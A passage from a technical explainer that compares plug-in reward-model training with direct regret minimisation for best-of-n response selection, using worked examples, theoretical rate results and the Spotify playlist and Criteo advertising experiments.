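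The Bradley–Terry loss gives a negative weight. With length in hundreds of words, its slope at $w = 0$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[1 \times (0.5 - 0.8) + 4 \times (0.5 - 0.4)\big] = +0.05,$$

and because the loss is convex, its minimum lies below zero. The pairs that differ by 400 words move the loss four times as fast for the same change in $w$, which outweighs the stronger preference in the other pairs. The fitted scorer always returns the shorter response and wins 40% of the time, less often than a coin toss.

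Changing to another convex loss does not help in this example. The hinge loss with weights of $|2p - 1|$ and SPO+ also reach their minimum at a negative $w$, for the same reason. Softmax-weighted regret is lowest at large positive $w$, where the regret is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for always returning the shorter response. But this loss is not convex, and at a temperature of 1, gradient descent from $w = 0$ moves in the wrong direction and settles near −0.28. It finds the better rule only if it starts above about +0.28. Dudík and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained classifiers directly on the loss from the classifiers' choices, so they ran the procedure 20 times from randomly perturbed starting weights and kept the run with the lowest training loss.

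## What the proofs show when the model can and cannot fit the truth

The scorer that used only length chose badly under the Bradley–Terry loss because no single weight on length could reproduce the annotators' preferences. A model class is misspecified if, like this one, it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and quality, and well-specified if it can. Most of the theoretical results comparing the plug-in and direct approaches depend on which case holds. When the class is well-specified, the theorems show an advantage for the plug-in approach, sometimes a large one. When it is misspecified, only the direct approach has a general guarantee of choosing about as well as the class allows.

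### Learning one threshold

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the two approaches on a problem small enough to solve by hand. In response-selection terms, each prompt has one feature $x$, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and two candidate responses, A with quality $x$ and B with quality $-x$. A's quality minus B's is $2x$, so A is better whenever $x$ is positive. Each of $n$ training observations gives $x$ and a measurement of A's quality, $y = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The measurement of B's quality is $-y$. The model predicts A's quality as $x - \theta$, so the system returns A when $x$ is above $\theta$. The model class is well-specified because $\theta = 0$ gives the true qualities.

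An error in $\theta$ matters only for prompts with $x$ between 0 and $\theta$. For those prompts the system returns the wrong response and loses $2|x|$, so

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = \int_0^{|\theta|} 2x \cdot \tfrac12\,dx = \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

The plug-in approach estimates $\theta$ by least squares, as the average of $x$ minus the average of $y$. This estimate equals the average noise with its sign reversed. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected regret is $\sigma^2/(2n)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 observations, the expected regret is 0.005, compared with 0.5 for choosing by coin toss.

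The direct approach picks the $\theta$ whose choices have the highest total measured quality on the training data. Its regret is hard to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated it 500 times at each of a range of sample sizes $n$ from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot of regret against $n$, the fitted slope was −1.02 for the plug-in approach, close to the −1 in the formula, and −0.669 for the direct approach. At those slopes, increasing $n$ from 32 to 2,048 divides the plug-in regret by about 70 and the direct regret by about 16.

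They explain that the direct approach ignores part of what the model implies. If two neighbouring training prompts have $x$ = 0.10 and 0.14, every $\theta$ between those values leads to the same choices on the training data, so the direct approach gives them all the same score. Least squares distinguishes between them because each $\theta$ predicts different qualities. Without noise, a single observation determines $\theta$ exactly, so the plug-in approach has no regret, while the regret of the direct approach shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$.

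With noise, the direct approach loses much more than it would from these small gaps between observations alone. A rough calculation recovers the slope of −2/3. To compare a positive $\theta$ with the correct threshold of 0, the direct approach uses only the observations between them, about $n\theta/2$ of the $n$ observations. Moving the threshold to $\theta$ lowers the true average quality by $\theta^2/2$, but noise in those observations shifts the measured difference by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\theta/n}$. The two are equal when $\theta$ is about $2(\sigma^2/n)^{1/3}$, so errors of that size are common. Regret is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as $n^{-2/3}$.

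Least squares, by contrast, uses every observation to estimate $\theta$, including one at $x = 0.9$, where the choice is obvious. This works only because the model has the right slope, so a prompt far from the threshold contains information about where the threshold is.

### Near-ties and the margin condition

Hu and colleagues extend the comparison to any choice from a finite list when the training data include the quality of every option. They first assume only that the model class contains the truth and has limited complexity. Both approaches then have regret of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so these slow rates favor neither approach.

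The slow rates describe a worst case that changes with the amount of data. For each $n$, there is a problem in which the two best responses differ by about $1/\sqrt n$, which is too little for $n$ noisy labels to detect. This gap shrinks as $n$ grows, whereas the gaps in a developer's own problem stay fixed as the developer collects more labels.

The margin condition measures how common near-ties are in a single problem. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in expected quality between the best candidate and the next one that is strictly worse. For some constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the condition requires

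$$P\big(0 < \Delta(X) \le \delta\big) \le (\gamma\delta)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. Every problem satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0$. If gaps near zero are no more concentrated than gaps of other sizes, as in the threshold example, $\alpha$ is 1. If no gap is smaller than some fixed amount, $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large.

To derive the plug-in rate, suppose the prediction errors are about $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$. They can reverse a choice only when the gap is of that size or smaller, which happens with probability of order $\varepsilon^\alpha$. Each such mistake loses at most about $\varepsilon$, so the regret is of order $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$, or $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. For the direct approach, Hu and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, again apart from logarithms, and show that no method can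 improve on that exponent if the only assumption is that the class contains the best rule.

| How common near-ties are | Direct approach | Plug-in approach |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction ($\alpha = 0$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| $\alpha = 2$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| No gap below a fixed size | close to $n^{-1}$ | faster than any power of $n$ |

At $\alpha = 1$, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with the plug-in approach and about 32 times as much with the direct approach.

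The fast plug-in rate requires predictions that are accurate for nearly every $x$, not only on average. A model with a small average error could still be badly wrong on the prompts where the choice is close. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet this requirement. A Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features should also meet it when pools have two candidates and quality means win rate, because fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression. This again assumes that annotators choose the way the fitted model describes.

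For best-of-n, $\alpha = 1$ is a reasonable guess, but near-ties become more common as the pool grows. If the candidates' qualities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top two differ in quality by less than 0.01 in about 4% of pools of four and 47% of pools of 64. The larger pool has a larger $\gamma$ but the same $\alpha$, so the exponents in the table don't change. When the top two are this close, choosing the second-best response instead of the best lowers quality by less than 0.01.

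The direct approach in these theorems minimises the training regret exactly. Developers would use a smooth surrogate such as softmax-weighted regret, which at a high temperature also uses observations far from the threshold. That may recover some of the lost speed, though these theorems do not show how much.

### The whole distribution of regret

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for decisions that vary continuously, such as how much stock to order. When the class is well-specified, both have regret of order $1/n$. In large samples, however, the plug-in approach has regret above any amount $t$ no more often than the direct approach does, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. The plug-in approach is therefore at least as good on average, and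 it is no more likely to produce very large regret.

A baker who loses one dollar for each unsold loaf and one dollar for each loaf short minimizes expected loss by baking the median of daily demand. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, whose median is $0.693\mu$. With the direct approach, the baker uses the median demand of the past $n$ days. With the plug-in approach, the baker multiplies average demand over those days by 0.693. Both estimates converge to the right number, but in large samples the direct estimate has variance $\mu^2/n$ and the plug-in estimate has variance $0.48\mu^2/n$. Regret near the best decision grows with the square of the error, so every percentile of the plug-in regret is 48% of the same percentile of the direct regret.

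The proof generalises this calculation. Near the optimum, regret is a quadratic function of the error in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates have the smallest attainable variance in large samples. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is also maximum likelihood estimation, so the same reasoning should favour it when annotators choose as the model describes.

Suppose instead that demand is spread evenly between 0 and 200 loaves, so the mean and the median are both 100. The plug-in baker, still assuming an exponential distribution, settles on 69 loaves and loses about 4.7 units a day more than necessary, no matter how long the records are. The direct baker settles on 100. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this reversal is general. Under misspecification, each approach's regret converges to a constant, and the direct approach's constant is never larger than the plug-in approach's.

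Best-of-n chooses among discrete responses, so this theorem applies to it only by analogy. The theorem's basic version also excludes models with more parameters than the decision has dimensions, including practically every neural network.

Hirano and Porter (2009) proved a result closer to the choice between two responses, and *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) explains it in a review of the econometric literature. The result applies to a yes-or-no decision in large samples when the two options are nearly tied. If a statistician acts whenever an efficient estimate of the effect is positive, no other way of using the data has a smaller worst-case regret.

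Raw estimates are not always the best ones to plug in, however. Opocher reports several studies in which shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common average, leads to better decisions. Suppose one response has a single rating of 4.0 and another has an average of 3.8 over ten ratings, while responses in general average 2.5. If the variance of quality across responses equals the variance of a single rating, the best predictions of their quality are 3.25 and 3.68. Choosing the response with the highest estimate is a plug-in method whether the estimates are raw or shrunken, but only the shrunken estimates lead to the second response, which is the better choice.

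### A line that cannot fit three kinds of prompt

Least squares can also fail without any noise. Suppose there are three equally common types of prompt, $x$ = 0, 1 and 2, and response A's lead over response B is −1, 8 and 1 respectively. A developer models this lead as a straight line in $x$. The least-squares line is $5/3 + x$, which is positive for all three types, so the system always returns A. This choice is wrong for the first type, where it loses 1, so the average regret is 1/3. The line $x - 0.5$ has the right sign for all three types and would give zero regret.

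| Prompt type | True lead of A | Least squares | $x - 0.5$ | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.67 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.67 | 1.5 | 2.01 |
| Summed squared error | | 42.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Average regret | | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

More data would not help, because the least-squares line is already the best fit to unlimited data. The lead of 8 pulls the whole line up, although any positive score would give the right choice for that type. The line also depends on how common each type is, so a change in prompts can change its choices.

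The last column gives the line that would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss with unlimited comparisons, if annotators' votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula with these leads as the true differences in reward. This line gives the correct choice on all three types. Vote shares level off as a lead grows, so most of the 8-point lead that throws off the least-squares fit has little effect on this one. SPO+ also succeeds, since the line $4.5x - 0.5$ meets its margin on every type.

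A plug-in method can therefore still choose well when the model is misspecified, but a good fit no longer guarantees it. The result depends on which errors the loss penalizes least. With the Bradley–Terry loss, those errors leave the choice of response correct in this example but make it wrong in the example with length.

### Guarantees relative to the best rule in a class

The direct approach replaces that luck with a guarantee. Regret has two parts, the loss from restricting the class and the loss from picking the wrong member of it:

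$$V(d^*) - V(\hat d) = \underbrace{V(d^*) - V(d_\Pi)}_{\text{limits of the class}} + \underbrace{V(d_\Pi) - V(\hat d)}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

Here $V$ is the average outcome under a rule, $d^*$ is the best rule overall, $d_\Pi$ is the best rule in the class $\Pi$, and $\hat d$ is the rule fitted to the data. The guarantee covers only the second part.

The proof does not require the class to contain the truth. Suppose the data give an estimate $\hat V(d)$ of each rule's value that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every rule in the class at once. The direct approach picks the rule with the highest estimate. The estimate for the best rule in the class is at most $\varepsilon$ too low, and the estimate for the chosen rule is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, so the chosen rule's true value is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best rule's.

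The difficulty is making the estimates accurate for all rules at once. A developer who searches among many rules tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck, and a richer class makes this more likely. Statisticians often measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules in the class can produce every possible assignment of two options. Rules of the form "A if $x$ is above $\theta$" have a VC dimension of 1, since they cannot assign A to a low value and B to a higher one. Linear rules on ten features have a VC dimension of 11.

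Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) prove in *Who Should Be Treated?* that the second part of the regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ when the assignment probabilities are known, as they are in a randomised trial. The result requires only weak assumptions about the data, and no method has a better rate in the worst case. If the probabilities are unknown, the rate they prove depends on how quickly estimates of the probabilities improve with more data, and it is generally slower.

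Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, recover the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in observational data by using doubly robust estimates. Their bound on the expected regret relative to the best rule in the class is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC}(\Pi)}{n}},$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. With linear rules on ten features, the square root is 0.1 for 1,100 patients and 0.01 for 110,000. Athey and Wager draw out what is surprising about such results, which is that a statistician can find a nearly best rule in the class even when the data are too few to estimate the effect accurately for each kind of patient.

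Athey and Wager's guarantee requires that the VC dimension grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, that the outcome and assignment models become accurate fast enough, and that every kind of patient have a real chance of each treatment. It also covers only methods that find the exact maximum, and they caution that it doesn't extend to convenient approximations such as support vector machines, which use a hinge loss. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) extends this kind of bound to more than two options, using a different measure of richness because the VC dimension applies only to two.

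A rule can be good relative to its class and still be bad. If the developer in the three-prompt example could only return A always or B always, the best choice would be always A, which has a regret of 1/3, the same as least squares. The direct approach would meet its guarantee by choosing it. The guaranteed rate is also slower than the plug-in rates for well-specified models, so protection against a wrong model requires more data when the model is right.

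### A surrogate loss that approaches the best rule

Exact minimisation is impractical for most models, and convex surrogates such as SPO+ have no general best-in-class guarantee. In *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, Gupta and Huang (2024) construct a differentiable loss that has this guarantee. They describe it as the first in the predict-then-optimise setting with a guarantee under misspecification.

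For a pool with scores $r_i$ and qualities $q_i$, the backward version of their loss estimates the quality of the chosen response as

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{h}\Big[\max_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - h q_i)\Big],$$

and training maximises the average of $\hat q$. The formula lowers each score by a small multiple $h$ of that candidate's quality and measures how far the top score falls. If the same candidate stays on top, the fall is $h$ times its quality, and dividing by $h$ gives the quality exactly. If another candidate overtakes it, the estimate comes out too low.

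Suppose two responses have scores 0.2 and 0 and qualities 0.8 and 0.3. With $h = 0.1$, the lowered scores are 0.12 and −0.03. The top score has fallen by 0.08, and dividing by $h$ gives $\hat q = 0.8$, the quality of the better response. With $h = 1$, the lowered scores are −0.6 and −0.3, so the top score has fallen by 0.5 and $\hat q$ is 0.5, which is too low. $\hat q$ equals the better response's quality only if that response's score leads by at least $h$ times the difference in quality.

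With two candidates, the loss is therefore a ramp, like the one Zhou and colleagues used. It equals the full regret while the worse response leads, falls to zero as the better response gains the required lead, and stays at zero after that. As $h$ shrinks, the ramp gets steeper and the loss approaches the true regret. Gupta and Huang suggest an $h$ of about $1/\sqrt n$, so that the loss gets closer to the true regret as data accumulate but stays smooth enough to train on.

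For choices from a finite list, Gupta and Huang prove that the rule that minimises their loss has regret, relative to the best rule in a misspecified class, that shrinks to zero at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$. The proof requires the scores to vary smoothly across prompts, and it fails if, for example, the model gives every prompt the same scores. The result is for the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, which can be intractable to find in the worst case. In their experiments, they started from the SPO+ solution and ran an ordinary gradient method for 100 passes through the data.

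Their simplest test resembles the three-prompt example. The feature $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the decision is whether to act. In the most misspecified case, the gain from acting rises in a straight line from −2 at $x = 0$ to 0.2 at $x = 0.55$ and stays at 0.2 after that. Acting is better whenever $x$ is above 0.5, so a straight line that crosses zero at 0.5 would give the right decision every time. But even with unlimited data, the least-squares line crosses zero at about 1.14. A rule based on that line fails to act when it should in nearly a third of all cases and loses about 42% of the gain the best rule would achieve.

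In simulations with this setup, regret went to zero as the training set grew only for the directional-gradient losses. For least squares, SPO+ and two other surrogates, it levelled off above zero. The noise in this test was asymmetric, which violates the conditions of the existing guarantees for SPO+, but SPO+ still suffered from misspecification when Gupta and Huang made the noise symmetric. When they changed the true gain to a straight line, they removed the misspecification that the new loss helps with, and every method lost less than 0.6% even with 20 training examples.

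### What carries over to neural reward models

None of these theorems was written for a large neural network trained by gradient descent. Most assume the loss is minimized exactly, which nobody can verify for such a network, and some limit the number of parameters. Any conclusions drawn from them about neural reward models are therefore inferences.

Flexibility weakens the case for direct training. In the three-prompt example, adding a squared term gives the curve $-1 + 17x - 8x^2$, which passes through all three points, and least squares then chooses perfectly. A network built on a language model can represent far more complicated relations than this. The closest evidence in these papers comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues on finding the shortest route through a grid with 40 road segments. They compared least squares with SPO+, which stood in for exact regret minimisation, on up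 to 1,000 training examples:

- With a linear model that contained the right terms, least squares had the lower regret.
- With a linear model on the five raw features, which could not fit the truth, SPO+ had the lower regret, though it was still far from good.
- With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth relation, least squares came close to its performance with the right terms, and SPO+ did worse.

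A developer with a large network and plenty of representative comparisons is probably closest to the third case, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss should help little and might make results worse.

The direct approach's guarantees are also less informative for large models. A linear scorer on top of a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of about 4,096. With 100,000 training comparisons, $\sqrt n$ is only 316, so Athey and Wager's condition provides little assurance. It would take nearly 17 million comparisons for $\sqrt n$ to reach 4,096. If the developer trains the whole network, with billions of parameters, the bound is useless.

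But the fast rates for the plug-in approach also weaken, because they assume that a simple model is correct. If the developer assumes only that quality varies smoothly with the features, the rate in Hu and colleagues' analysis depends on the number of features. With ten features, one degree of smoothness and $\alpha = 1$, regret falls as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. With thousands of features, the guarantee is practically useless.

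Learning is impossible in the worst case without a smoothness assumption, the assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes. Opocher describes a 2009 proof by Stoye that, without this assumption and when people's characteristics are continuous, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret ignores the data and chooses by coin toss. Nearly every candidate response is a new text, so a reward model depends entirely on what its architecture and pretraining imply about which texts are alike. That implied similarity is part of the model's specification, and it can be wrong in a network of any size.

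Limited data can also bring back misspecification, because developers stop training early or penalise complicated fits to keep a flexible network from memorising noisy labels. If a penalty halves the curvature of the fit through the three prompt types but leaves the underlying line unchanged, the predicted leads become 0.33, 5.33 and 2.33, and the system again returns A for the first type, where B is better. This mistake occurs whenever the penalty removes more than 37.5% of the curvature, even though the class still contains the truth. A scorer trained on a direct loss with the same penalty could choose correctly with no curvature. By this reasoning, direct training is most likely to help with small scorers, strong regularisation or few labels per kind of prompt, provided that noise in the regret estimates doesn't outweigh the gain.

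A larger network cannot make up for missing information about the user. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt are beginners, for whom a plain answer is better than a technical one by 2, and 40% are experts, for whom the technical answer is better by 4. A system that sees only the prompt must give everyone the same answer. The technical answer is the better choice, but it loses 2 for each beginner, an average of 1.2 per user, compared with a system that knows whether the user is a beginner or an expert. Opocher traces the analysis of such losses to a 2004 paper by Manski, who showed that they remain even with unlimited data. Dividing people into finer groups removes the loss but leaves fewer observations in each group.

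The plug-in and direct approaches both incur the loss of 1.2, and preference labels can add to it. If each user votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain answer wins 88% of beginners' votes and 2% of experts', or 54% overall. A perfectly flexible reward model fitted to these votes scores the plain answer higher, and returning that answer loses another 0.4 per user on average. Training directly for win rate would lead to the same choice, because the votes don't show that the choice matters more to experts. With ratings that measured quality on a common scale, squared error and regret would both lead to the technical answer.

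## Randomised experiments on playlists and advertising

Proofs can establish which approach should perform better under stated assumptions, but experiments are needed to measure the difference in practice. In the largest experiment, Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared outcome prediction, effect prediction and direct assignment on the same Spotify listeners. A comparison on data from the advertising company Criteo did not include a direct approach, but it shows that the target closest to the decision is not always the best one to predict.

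### Four playlist systems at Spotify

Spotify personalises some playlists for each listener. When a listener selected one of these during the experiment, Spotify picked one of four systems at random to choose and rank the songs. The data contain 770 million observations, 86.68% for the system already in use and 4.44% for each of three new ones. The outcome was the number of songs streamed, and the task was to decide which system each listener should get.

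The models could use five categorical features: country (19 values), subscription type (8), playlist (6), time since joining (4) and platform, such as iOS or Android (3). These allow 10,944 combinations, so any policy can be written as a table with at most that many rows, each containing one of the four systems.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues used decision trees for all three approaches, so that differences in performance would come from the loss, not the type of model. A decision tree repeatedly splits the listeners by their features and makes one prediction for each final group.

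- **Outcomes.** The tree minimises the squared error in predicted streams.
- **Effects.** Three trees, one for each new system, predict the gain over the existing system. No listener's own gain is observable, so each tree predicts a stand-in whose average equals the average gain. For listeners who got the new system, the stand-in is their streams divided by the probability of getting it. For those who got the existing system, it is minus their streams divided by the probability of getting that one.
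- **Assignments.** The tree predicts which system each listener received, weighting mistakes by streams as in outcome weighted learning.

The direct tree did not minimise regret exactly. The software could not choose splits by weighted error, so it used a common substitute, weighted Gini impurity, which measures how evenly a group's total weight is divided among the four systems. Suppose light listeners stream 10 songs with one system and 11 with another, while heavy listeners stream 100 and 110. Separating light from heavy listeners makes predictions of streams much more accurate, so an outcome tree would make that split early. But the split does not reduce Gini impurity, because the two systems' shares of the weight are the same in both groups, and it does not change which system is best for either group.

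Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested the policies with nested cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, held out each in turn, and used cross-validation within the other nine to choose each tree's settings, based on that approach's own loss. They then estimated each policy's value from the held-out listeners whose assigned system matched the policy's recommendation, again weighting each by one over the assignment probability. A match on a new system therefore counts about 22.5 times and a match on the existing one about 1.15 times. Only about 12% of the observations match the direct policy, but that is still about 93 million.

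### A gain of 0.83 percentage points

No single system was clearly best for everyone. Giving all listeners the system with the highest average did not significantly increase streams, and which system that was varied between the ten rounds. All three personalised policies did better:

| Approach | Squared error on outcomes | Squared error on effects | Increase in streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome prediction | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
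| Effect prediction | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Direct assignment | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

To fill in the error columns, Fernández-Loría and colleagues kept each tree's groups of listeners but changed what it predicted for each group. Each approach did best at the task it was trained for, and the direct tree had the largest error on effects. The stand-in multiplies the streams of anyone who got a new system by about 20, and the resulting noise makes up nearly all of the effect error, so the trees' effect errors differ by less than 0.1%. Someone comparing the trees by these errors would have seen almost no difference and picked the wrong one.

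The preprint's abstract gives the main result as a 28% larger increase in engagement, which compares the two gains with each other (3.71% is about 1.29 times 2.88%). If the existing system produced 1,000 streams, outcome prediction would produce 1,028.8 and direct assignment 1,037.1, a difference of 0.83 percentage points of the original total. That could still be worthwhile for a company of Spotify's size, since it requires only a change in how the tree is fitted.

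The direct and effect policies gave each system to almost the same share of listeners. Both kept 9.3% on the existing system, and their shares for each new system differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The difference in streams must therefore come from which listeners got each system, not from how many did.

All three approaches should find the best policy with enough data, but the loss still mattered with more than half a billion training observations because they were divided among many combinations. An even split over the 10,944 combinations would give about 2,800 observations of each new system per combination. If the standard deviation of streams equals their mean, an average over 2,800 listeners has a standard error of about 1.9%, which is large compared with a total gain of 3.7%. Many combinations are also much rarer than average.

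### Forests, linear models and fewer features

The advantage of direct assignment depended on how much information the models had and how easily they overfitted. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found essentially no difference between direct assignment and outcome prediction with only three features, or between direct assignment and effect prediction with one or two. Direct assignment began to outperform the other methods as they added features, which gave the trees more ways to split listeners for reasons unrelated to the choice of system.

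They also repeated the comparison with linear models and with random forests, which average the predictions of many trees to reduce the noise of any one tree. Direct assignment had a smaller advantage with both than with single trees. The advantage remained statistically significant with linear models, but with forests it was significant only over effect prediction and no longer over outcome prediction.

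The forest result is probably more informative for reward models than the headline result. Linear models did substantially worse than trees and forests under all three approaches, so a developer would have little reason to use them here. Large neural networks are more like forests than linear models because they can represent interactions between features, and with forests the experiment found no significant difference between the direct approach and predicting outcomes. That doesn't prove the two are equal, but it is what we would expect from the theory for a flexible model with plenty of data.

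### Targeting advertisements without data on the advertised

An advertiser with a limited budget wants to reach the people an ad will persuade, but many firms target the people most likely to buy. This practice seems wasteful, because some of those people would have bought anyway. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested it on data that Criteo had released from several trials. In each trial, Criteo excluded a random part of the population from targeting (*High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, 2022).

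The data cover 13,979,592 users, 85% of them in the advertising group, which advertisers tried to reach. Fernández-Loría and Provost list 11 anonymised features, while *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) lists 12. The latter paper also reports that, in a 10% sample, 0.31% of the advertising group converted, meaning that they took the action the advertiser wanted, compared with 0.20% of the other users. In the first release of the data, only 3.65% of the advertising group saw an ad, according to *Individual Treatment Prescription Effect Estimation in a Low Compliance Setting* (2020).

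Fernández-Loría and Provost trained two trees on 80% of the users. A causal tree used both treated and untreated users to estimate how much advertising raised each user's chance of converting. An ordinary tree used only the untreated users to predict the chance of converting without advertising. It therefore had about 1.7 million training users instead of 11.2 million, and no information on how people respond to ads.

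They then ranked the remaining 20% by each tree's scores and estimated the conversion rate from targeting any given share of users, starting from the top. If $D = 1$ marks the users a tree would target, $T = 1$ those in the advertising group and $Y = 1$ those who converted, the estimate is

$$P(D{=}1)\,E[Y \mid T{=}1, D{=}1] + P(D{=}0)\,E[Y \mid T{=}0, D{=}0].$$

Criteo assigned the groups at random, so the outcomes of users in the advertising group whom a tree would target can be used to estimate what would happen to everyone it would target. Outcomes in the other group give the same kind of estimate for the users it would leave out. The ordinary tree did at least as well as the causal tree at every budget, even though the causal tree had more than six times as much data. Small differences between the curves mean little, because the untreated part of the test set contains only about 800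 conversions.

Both trees rank users by a prediction, so this comparison gives no direct evidence for or against training on regret. It does count against a simpler argument for direct training, that a model should always be fitted to the quantity closest to the decision. The ad's effect is closer to the decision than the baseline conversion rate is, but predicting the effect did not help.

### Why an easier target can work better

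A proxy target is a quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. It helps when it ranks options in nearly the same order as the quantity that matters and is much easier to estimate. Suppose an ad raises everyone's chance of converting by half. If one group converts at 0.1% without the ad and another at 0.4%, the ad adds 0.05 percentage points in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The second group should therefore get the ad first.

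With 20,000 users from each group and Criteo's 85/15 split, ranking the groups by their conversion rates without the ad gets the order wrong about 1% of the time, compared with about 15% for ranking them by estimated effect. The estimated effects are less reliable because the difference between the groups' effects is half the difference between their baseline rates, and each estimate contains noise from both treated and untreated users. With ten times as many users, both rankings would almost always be right, so using the baseline rate as a proxy would no longer help.

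The baseline rate is a poor estimate of the effect. For the second group, it is 0.4%, while the effect is 0.2%. But it overstates the effect more where the effect is larger, which widens the gap between the groups and makes noise less likely to reverse their order. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) proves that bias of this kind improves the expected ordering. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) concludes that a firm may sometimes be able to target an intervention effectively before trying it on anyone.

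The order can also reverse. Fernández-Loría and Loría use a model in which each person acts if the benefit exceeds a threshold, and a nudge adds a fixed amount to the benefit. People near the threshold are the easiest to move. With a nudge of 0.5 in their logistic version, a person's chance of acting rises from 1% to 1.6%, from 10% to 15.5% or from 44% to 56%, but only from 90% to 93.7%. Ranking people by their baseline rate correctly orders them by the nudge's effect as long as nearly everyone is below about 44%, which is usually true in advertising because conversion rates are low.

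In customer retention, by contrast, Fernández-Loría and Provost note that outcome models have performed poorly. The customers most likely to leave may do so whatever the firm offers, and some offers make customers more likely to leave. A proxy also only ranks people. A firm that wants to advertise wherever the expected gain exceeds the cost can't decide from a baseline rate of 0.4% and needs at least some randomised data to set a cutoff.

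The same reasoning applies to the choice of labels for a reward model. A developer might have a few thousand noisy measurements of whether responses solved users' problems and millions of comparisons by annotators. If annotators usually prefer the responses with better outcomes, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons could choose better than a model trained to minimise regret on the few measured outcomes. If annotators systematically prefer responses that sound confident but fail, more comparisons will only make the model fit the wrong order more closely.

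### Later tests on the Criteo data

Fernández-Loría and Loría repeated the comparison with boosted trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained on 10 million users and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The model of conversion rates again ranked users best, although its scores were far too high to be used as estimates of the ad's effect. Several other methods of estimating effects did no better at ranking. The worst of their three main models estimated the ad's effect on website visits instead of conversions. Even so, among the tenth of users it ranked highest, the ad's effect on conversions was about seven times the average.

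*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) is a useful check from a different research group, with data better suited to estimating effects. It fitted forests to 320,000 users, half of them treated, so untreated users were no longer scarce. For conversions, ranking by baseline rate and ranking by estimated effect did not differ significantly. For visits, the effect model scored 25% higher on a measure that gives extra weight to the highest-ranked users, but its advantage disappeared once a policy targeted more than 10% of users.

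The difference between the two outcomes is consistent with the noise explanation. The training sample contained about 14,000 visits but only 800 conversions, so the effect on visits was much easier to learn. For conversions, the proxy has clearly won only in comparisons where a small share of users was untreated, so a developer with balanced data should expect a result closer to a tie.

### What random assignment does and does not settle

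Random assignment makes the groups comparable, even in ways that nobody recorded, so differences between their average outcomes come from the treatments. The assignment probabilities are also known, so the estimated value of a policy is unbiased however badly the model behind it predicts. This allows a fair comparison of plug-in and direct approaches. Records of ordinary use do not guarantee comparable groups or unbiased estimates, because past choices depended on expected results.

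But the experiments differ greatly from choosing among candidate responses in other respects. Spotify had four fixed options, and even the new systems had about 34 million observations each, whereas nearly every candidate response is new. The Criteo task had only two options and involved ranking users for a limited budget. A closer parallel to this task in language models would be deciding which prompts should get extra computing time. A baseline score for each prompt might help with that decision, but it could not help choose between two responses to the same prompt.

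The features were also coarse. Two Spotify listeners with the same country, subscription, playlist, tenure and platform always got the same system, whatever music they liked. Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain that practical limits can rule out useful features such as how long a listener has been active in a session, because the company would have to switch systems while the person was listening. A reward model reads the whole prompt and response, so it has much more information about which option is better and many more ways to overfit.

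The 3.71% is an estimate from recorded data, not the result of deploying the policy. The calculation treats each playlist as a separate decision and assumes that listeners would respond as they did during the experiment. It can't show whether people would tire of a system if they got it every time for months, or whether more streams would mean more satisfied listeners. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained the direct policy on streams, a proxy for engagement that they chose partly because other measures were noisier.

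## Simulations in which every outcome is known

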